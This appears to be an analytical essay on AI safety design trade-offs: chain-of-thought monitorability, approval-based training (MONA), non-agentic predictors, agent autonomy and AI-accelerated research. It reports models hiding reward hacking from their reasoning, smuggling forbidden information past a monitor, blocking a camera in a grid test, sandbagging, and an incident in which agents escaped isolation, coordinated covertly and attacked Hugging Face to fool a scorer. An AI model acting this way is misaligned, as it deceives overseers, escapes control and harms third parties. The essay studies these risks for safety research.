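The quickest measures grade the text alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a language model to grade transcripts for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored well on both, but so would a convincing derivation written after the model had settled on its answer. The paper presents the method as a complement to tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring.

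OpenAI's 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments, come closer to testing what caused the behaviour. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell why its behaviour changed. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question 30 times without a hint and 30 times with a hint that the answer is B. Suppose the model picks B 6 times without the hint and 21 times with it. The estimated effect of the hint is 21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5. Since 0.7 of the hinted runs ended in B, the hint accounts for about 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of those answers. If the hint never appears in the transcripts, they omit the main reason for those answers.

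Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems. The monitor has to work out which solution the model used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score for these evaluations is called g-mean². In its basic form, it is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

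By these measures, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The clearest failure was on a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), where monitorability was very low. This is worrying because a sycophantic model could mislead its developers about its safety.

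### The price of staying readable

OpenAI also examined what a developer would have to give up to get a more readable model. A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test the effect, the company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range. It gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models.

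In general, a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model reached similar capability and was easier to monitor, but needed more compute to answer each question. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. Spending it on longer reasoning by the large model would have given slightly better capability but much less monitorability.

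To illustrate the cost with invented numbers, suppose the small model has a quarter of the large one's weights, so each token takes about a quarter of the compute. If the large model writes 1,000 tokens for a typical task and the small one needs 6,000, the small one uses 6,000 × ¼ = 1,500 units of compute against 1,000, which raises the bill by half. Even if the small model writes twice as fast, its answer takes three times as long to arrive. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this waiting time, which could matter more to customers than the bill.

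The experiment has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend in monitorability, possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might be worse for unfamiliar work. Still, this kind of safety tax is easier to accept than most because it adds to running costs without delaying a release, and a lab could confine it to the riskiest tasks, as Gooen proposes.

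Asking the model about its work afterwards takes less compute, and the developer needs to do it only when it wants a closer look. OpenAI kept the original question, reasoning and answer in the model's context and added questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model then wrote a new chain of thought before replying, which gave the monitor more to read. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the useful admissions were mostly in the new reasoning. These results are preliminary.

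Forgoing a looped or latent architecture also puts a company at a disadvantage, though outsiders can't yet calculate how large. If a hypothetical looped design reached the same capability with 20% less training compute, the readable design would need 1.25 times as much compute as the looped one. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress used earlier, that would mean a delay of about a month and a half. Running costs might also differ. The delay would be modest for a company with a lead of several months but large for one only a few weeks ahead.

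### Why penalties spoil the evidence

Penalising a model when its reasoning reveals cheating can train it to cheat without saying so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses half a point whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, so they earn 0.6 points on average. A shortcut always passes the tests. It earns 0.5 points if the agent mentions it, which is less than honest attempts earn, but the full point if the agent doesn't. Training raises the probability of the highest-scoring behaviour, so in this example it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

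Baker and colleagues found that, under too much of this pressure, models kept cheating and learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning. They too speak of a monitorability tax, meaning that developers may have to accept some misbehaviour they could have trained away on the surface, in order to keep the transcript informative. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz makes this a general rule that developers should train on the final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

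Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the course of training, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, but open talk of hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its transcripts would have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

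*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with these figures. The passage also describes a similar run in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the model's thoughts from the scoring process. This makes it much more likely that the penalty, rather than drift during training, caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

The 61% drop is in hacking-related vocabulary, not in the number of hacks the model admitted. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary fell by much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. Counting suspicious words would therefore have been a very misleading way to monitor the model, and reading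 for meaning would have been somewhat less misleading.

This was one small run, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model. It is still strong evidence for the mechanism, because nobody set out to demonstrate it. It also shows that a developer can accidentally damage its own evidence just by giving a scoring program the whole transcript instead of only the answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves the transcript alone, seems less harmful. OpenAI followed two of its frontier training runs and found no material loss of monitorability, and some improvement in the early steps. But the company says training could still reduce monitorability. For example, limits on reasoning length reward a model for writing less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers.

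A related worry is that models will learn to shape their transcripts at will. OpenAI calls this ability "CoT controllability", which is confusing because the model has the control, and more of it is worse for people. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but it declined with longer reasoning and additional post-training, and the company thought it was unlikely to be a major risk for now. By November OpenAI was less optimistic, having found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both strengthen this control.

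*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training models to write reasoning that helps a monitor, rather than using a penalty. It reports gains both for models whose monitorability had deteriorated and for models where it hadn't. If the gains last, a developer could restore some of the monitorability lost through better pretraining. But like a penalty, this method puts training pressure on the reasoning that the monitor relies on as evidence, and the paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to evade the monitor. Until someone tests that, it would be unwise to rely on a transcript more because the developer trained the model to make it look informative.

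### What the labs promise

OpenAI has made the most specific public commitments. According to Guan and colleagues, it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought, and to evaluate monitorability continually. It has also promised to publish monitorability results in the system cards (safety reports) of future frontier reasoning models, and has added them to the cards of several older models. The promise to publish lasts as long as monitoring reasoning remains an important layer of OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides whether it does. None of these commitments rules out a looped architecture.

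Google has committed to training its models without penalising what they write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental penalty as an example of why. Gemini models may have a different weakness, though. Cheng points out that they tend to have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In November 2026 Cheng noted that its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores and are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. These discussions could be sensible preparation as the safeguard becomes less effective, but they could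 also make it easier to abandon before a replacement works.

The European Union adds some outside pressure. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and the EU's code of practice has them file these reports with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Regulators can learn from a filing that monitorability has declined, but the filing doesn't by itself oblige anyone to reverse it.

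A lab has a commercial reason to defect because, as Hashim explains, recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The company would benefit immediately and on every query, while the downside is a greater chance of missing misbehaviour that may never occur. A lab can also defect gradually. It can add one loop, keep most of the transcript and reasonably maintain that its model is still monitorable, then do the same with the next model. This would be harder to notice than what happens in *AI 2027*, where the fictional company makes the whole move at once.

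Even a rumour that a rival has given up monitorability may tempt others to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, thinks Pachocki answered the Astra report quickly to prevent a misunderstanding that could have started a race to the bottom on monitorability. Pachocki (2026), in an essay also titled *An Alien Mind*, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

Safety researchers disagree about how much monitorability companies may trade for performance. Some hold that companies should trade none, because the first exception destroys the norm. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, similarly argues that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. A strict rule is easy to state and hard to evade, but read literally it would forbid most progress in AI, because better pretraining also weakens monitorability. For the same reason, a ban on loops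 alone would leave a major cause of the decline in place. Requiring a minimum level of measured monitorability would cover both causes, but it would depend much more on the quality of the measurements.

### Signs that readability is being lost

The most direct sign of whether a model reasons in readable words is what it can do without writing anything down. draganover asks every frontier lab to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model can do only a few minutes' worth of work without written reasoning, a long and complicated plan probably has to appear in the transcript. A clean transcript is much weaker evidence that there is no such plan if the model can do several hours' worth.

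Outsiders can also follow the monitorability scores in system cards, provided they compare models at similar capability and reasoning effort. Some apparent drops are noise. In one OpenAI test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to collapse late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that this was noise, because the model had almost stopped sandbagging and the monitor was looking for a motive behind mostly ordinary mistakes. With their corrected method, they report no score for an intervention test when fewer than 10% of its problems show a real effect. A single missing score may therefore be good news, but if a system card had no monitorability section at all, OpenAI would have broken its promise or stopped considering the safeguard important.

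Another warning sign is a new model that matches the old one's results on hard problems with far fewer reasoning tokens, though it may only have become less repetitive. The warning is stronger if a monitor that reads the reasoning also loses its advantage over one that sees only actions and outputs, because the transcript is then adding little. Where a company shows the full chain of thought, anyone can run this comparison or grade the text with the prompt that Emmons and colleagues published.

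Some changes will escape notice because nobody has built the right test yet. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, but people didn't know this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist. Outsiders also have trouble learning about a model's architecture. The public learned about Astra's reported loops from an anonymous source, after OpenAI had already built the model.

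## How the system is trained and how freely it may act

A company that keeps its model's reasoning readable still has to decide what to reward in training and how much the finished agent may do without asking anyone. In both cases, the safer choice usually means giving up some useful behaviour that people can't easily predict or check.

### Rewarding results or approving steps

The usual way to train an agent is to reward its results, whether or not anyone understands the steps that led to them. This outcome-based training takes less human effort because nobody has to judge the steps, and it can produce strategies that people have never thought of. The best-known example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

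In Go, the score measures exactly what the designers want, which is winning, but for most real work it only approximates what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that strong enough optimisation can lead a system to systematically exploit small flaws in its score.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed an alternative called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) explain in *MONA*, an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. If rᵢ is the reward at step i and the task has T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to choose the step that maximises, on average,

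rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval, Aᵢ, so the agent learns to maximise

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The agent can carry out long plans, but training rewards a step only if the overseer can see why it is useful. This removes the incentive for reward hacking that requires two or more steps working together. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer at each step, for example by making a bad step sound sensible.

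### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same scores.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, so users lost nothing from the lower reward.

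The second setting was a loan decision. The model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to get the information past the monitor, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the form. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. MONA did give up some accuracy, but only the accuracy that came from using nationality, which the lender had ruled out.

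The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid puzzle in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. If pushing in one box took 5 moves and blocking the camera to push in both took 15 (invented figures), the scores would be 0.95 and 1.85. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earned no approval and the agent didn't learn to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses data that Google DeepMind released from a version using a neural network. In that data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

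These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence about frontier agents. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also had to tell the model it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise performed too well for training to improve it much.

### What approval costs

MONA would probably never have produced AlphaGo's Move 37, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training.

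MONA loses capability when the overseer fails to recognise good plans, so the size of the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval score correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. MONA can therefore do better than simply imitating the expert, and if the overseer had perfect foresight, it would find the best possible strategy.

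Trying to improve the overseer by letting it see how things turn out brings the problem back. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model finished the job, and the model being trained learned to pass nationality to the copy. An overseer therefore has to predict what a step will achieve without checking the result, and having people do this is slow and expensive.

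Heath tried training a less resource-intensive overseer from examples. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath attributes this to too little training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that the overseer prevented it, because an agent that can't reliably push one box into a hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two.

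Developers can also choose a point between the two methods by having training count the real rewards for the next few steps and use approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, counting more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. MONA also does not stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them, so the developer has to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

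In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems. They thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to find them. By late 2026, that exception probably covers many more systems.

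### Systems that predict without pursuing goals

Approval-based training still produces an agent, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build powerful systems that aren't agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

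One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available evidence. Another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If asked whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, the system might return a probability of 70% with the supporting arguments, but it wouldn't try to arrange a trial. It would start afresh with each question.

Today's language models make predictions, but they learn by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes two changes to this training. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human statements instead of copying them. Training would also never reward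 a prediction for its effects on the world, which rules out outcome-based reinforcement learning.

The accompanying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm through its answers alone, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them.

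If the larger system needs to act, separate code that people can audit chooses the action and queries the predictor about the risk. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set threshold compared with staying silent. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 1. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.1, so the system gives it. The rule is much stricter about creating a new danger than about slightly increasing an existing one, even though the second answer adds slightly more risk in absolute terms.

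The proof sets requirements for labelling the training data but gives no finished algorithm for meeting them, which leaves the hardest engineering still to be done. It covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or dangers that the data don't reveal. An agent built on top of the predictor would need its own safety case. LawZero proposes experiments to test the proof's assumptions.

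### The capability argument for agents

People mostly want AI to get work done, and a system that only answers questions leaves the work to them. It also can't try something, see what happens and adjust. Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI in biomedicine needs to reason over days to months and learn from feedback that is sparse, late and unreliable.

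Agents have also produced impressive research. *ScientistTwo* (2026), by Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google Cloud, describes an agent that worked on 107 problems from recent publications and beat the best human result on 86 of them, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. These were AI problems, where an agent can run its own code and get a score quickly, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for each result.

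Bengio and colleagues reply that science doesn't need agents to this extent. A predictor can estimate what each possible experiment would reveal, and people can use those estimates to decide which to run. Zitnik's proposal is fairly close, since scientists would choose the experiments while AI keeps revising the hypotheses. The reply is persuasive for laboratory science, where people control the equipment anyway and the experiments take most of the time, but much less so for programming or office work, where customers are paying mostly to have the steps carried out.

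A predictor could be both accurate and safe and still be a poor substitute for an agent that finishes the job overnight, so LawZero's claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" doesn't show that a predictor can replace an agent.

The two designs can also work together. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the risk of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The agent keeps most of its usefulness, so companies are more likely to adopt this approach. But the short-term version would start from an existing frontier model, which has already learned by imitating people, so it would provide weaker assurance than a predictor trained from scratch.

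### How long an agent works alone

A company that does build an agent has to decide how long the agent may work before someone checks on it. Suppose an agent has a hypothetical 2% chance each hour of starting something it shouldn't. The chance of this happening at least once is 15% over 8 hours and 77% over 72 hours. Checking every 8 hours doesn't change those odds, but a problem that the reviewer notices at the next check can't have continued for more than 8 hours.

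Nine half-hour checks over 72 hours would take four and a half hours of an engineer's time, and the agent would also sit idle whenever nobody was available to do a check. This is a small burden for a task that would otherwise take an engineer two weeks, but for thousands of agents doing routine jobs, it could cancel out most of the savings.

Farquhar and colleagues' advice about step size is useful here too. The agent should do no more between checks than the reviewer can evaluate accurately, and should not have time to do unacceptable damage. Checking at fixed intervals of some number of hours achieves this only roughly, because a fast agent with access to live systems can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. It often makes more sense to require approval for particular actions, such as deleting data or contacting outsiders, and let the agent do everything else alone.

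### Memory and learning after release

An agent that remembers earlier jobs doesn't have to relearn a company's software for each new one, but it can also carry over a mistake, a bad instruction or a half-finished plan. The Scientist AI avoids this by keeping no memory between questions. For an ordinary agent, an easier precaution is to store its memory as text that people can read, and to delete whatever the next job doesn't need.

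Learning after release is harder to control if it changes the model's weights, because nobody can read the changes. If a company tests a model in January and lets it learn from its work until June, it ends up using a model that nobody has tested. The company could instead collect the lessons, train an updated version and test that before switching over. The delay in learning would matter little in a field that changes slowly, but more in the sort of research Zitnik describes, where each new result should change what the system does next.

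### Letting agents communicate

Agents that communicate can divide up a large job and check one another's work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for papers and a chat workspace for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier reports that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. This suggests that communication helps mainly by reducing errors, at least in research of this kind.

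The drawback is that an agent can pick up goals as well as facts from other agents. A supervisor also has to follow what the group is doing, which may not be obvious from any single transcript. One compromise is to let agents communicate only about a shared task and only through a channel the company records. OpenAI had roughly this arrangement for some agents and intended to keep most others isolated.

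### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them then communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

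These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, worked with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research on the investigation. The investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less. The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden data, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

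Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that put in the most reasoning effort drove the incident.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, often after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code, but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A few refused to take part.

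#### Lessons for design

The incident supports the case against rewarding results alone. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced them. It is now adding graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should help with impossible tasks, where an agent previously had nothing to gain by stopping. But adding these graders is not the same as using MONA. In the programming and loan experiments, ordinary training also scored individual steps, and the models still learned to cheat because the final reward continued to influence the earlier steps.

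The incident also shows that switching off a communication tool may not be enough to keep agents apart. OpenAI believes the unauthorised contact grew out of training other agents to work in teams. It often began when one agent left a note for its own later use and another found it, so memory and communication are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI erased an earlier message board in early July when it rebuilt the affected server, but this did not remove the tendency the agents had learned in training, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

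Much of the failure was in supervision, though, which a company could fix without changing the agents. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses in its products. In a later test, the ChatGPT setup and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, and it says its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This strongly supports keeping reasoning readable, provided someone acts on the alerts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

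#### Limits of the evidence

Nobody ran the same test with agents trained by approval, with shorter time limits, or without training in teamwork. The incident therefore can't show which of these changes would have prevented it, or how much each would have reduced the agents' capability. It also can't show how often agents in ordinary jobs would behave this way, since these agents had instructions to hack something and many had no legitimate way to succeed.

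METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the teamwork explanation is OpenAI's own. The investigators spent six days at the company and had to rely on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out deception. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says no unexplained removal affected its conclusions.

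The broad facts are still well supported, because METR had the messages as well as the agents' reasoning. Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development.

### Comparing the options

A company can adopt most of these options separately and keep the most expensive ones for agents that could do the most damage.

| Safer option | Capability given up | Control gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
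| Approve steps instead of rewarding results | Good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance | Training no longer rewards multi-step schemes that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Build a predictor instead of an agent | Finishing jobs without people or extra software | Any action goes through code that people can audit |
| Use a predictor as a guardrail on an agent | Some speed, and harmless actions blocked by mistake | A chance to stop a dangerous action before it happens |
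| Check on agents more often | Cheap overnight and multi-day work | Less time for a problem to grow before someone can step in |
| Clear or limit memory between jobs | Familiarity with earlier work | Fewer mistakes and unwanted plans carried into the next job |
| Retest before using a model that has learned from its work | Immediate improvement from experience | Safety tests that describe the model in use |
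| Restrict communication between agents | Shared discoveries, division of labour and some error-checking | Fewer ways for bad goals to spread, and less activity to monitor |

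## How much AI research to hand to AI, and how fast

Frontier labs give some of their longest and least supervised jobs to AI agents that help build the next model. These agents write training code, run experiments and look for ways to get more capability from the same chips. If they succeed, the next model is better at research and can take on more of it, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company can decide how far this process goes by choosing which research jobs to give to AI and how carefully people check the results.

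### How the loop works

Building a model involves engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means deciding what to try and interpreting the results. At Anthropic, Claude has taken over much of the engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

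Claude can also run experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People still choose most of the problems, and they decide which results to trust.

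Whether the loop keeps getting faster depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does research faster, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that research speed first doubles after 12 months. If each later doubling takes the same amount of work, the next takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on, so all the later doublings fit into one more year. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, each still takes 12 months. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow the loop in either case.

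Human review doesn't speed up in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, an engineer who spends the same hours on review now has an eighth as much time for each line. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck once people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

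Labs could remove that bottleneck by letting AI do the reviewing too. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. When the company tested it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a good addition to human checking, but it missed the other two-thirds. A lab that relies on it alone works faster but loses the people most likely to notice when something is wrong with both the code and the reviewer.

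### How strong the loop is

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

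The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would make using AI to build AI the largest source of extra speed at Anthropic now.

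Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have resolved the question.

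The factor of two matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses it as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below a doubling and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company can honestly report being on either side of the threshold, so it is a poor trigger for any burdensome precaution.

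#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them c and a. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, the algorithms' new growth rate is 2(c + a) − c, or 2a + c. Compared with the old rate, that is an increase by a factor of

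2 + c/a.

If compute previously contributed 50% to 100% as much as algorithms, the factor is 2.5 to 3, which is Cotra's estimate.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra widens the speed-up to a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since ideas get harder to find, the current figure may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

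The result is quite sensitive to squaring the speed-up. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would take about 4 times the labour instead of 6.25. Staff estimates are also weak support. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate of about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

#### Other explanations

Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that this earlier jump was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may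 simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

This is a serious alternative to METR's 80%, but it can't easily explain the pretraining results. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.025 in seven months of 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about data that Anthropic released in December.

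Something other than reinforcement learning therefore improved at both companies. Help from AI could explain this, but so could more compute or renewed attention to pretraining after two years in which reasoning gave easier gains. OpenAI's capability scores have not accelerated by anything like a factor of seven.

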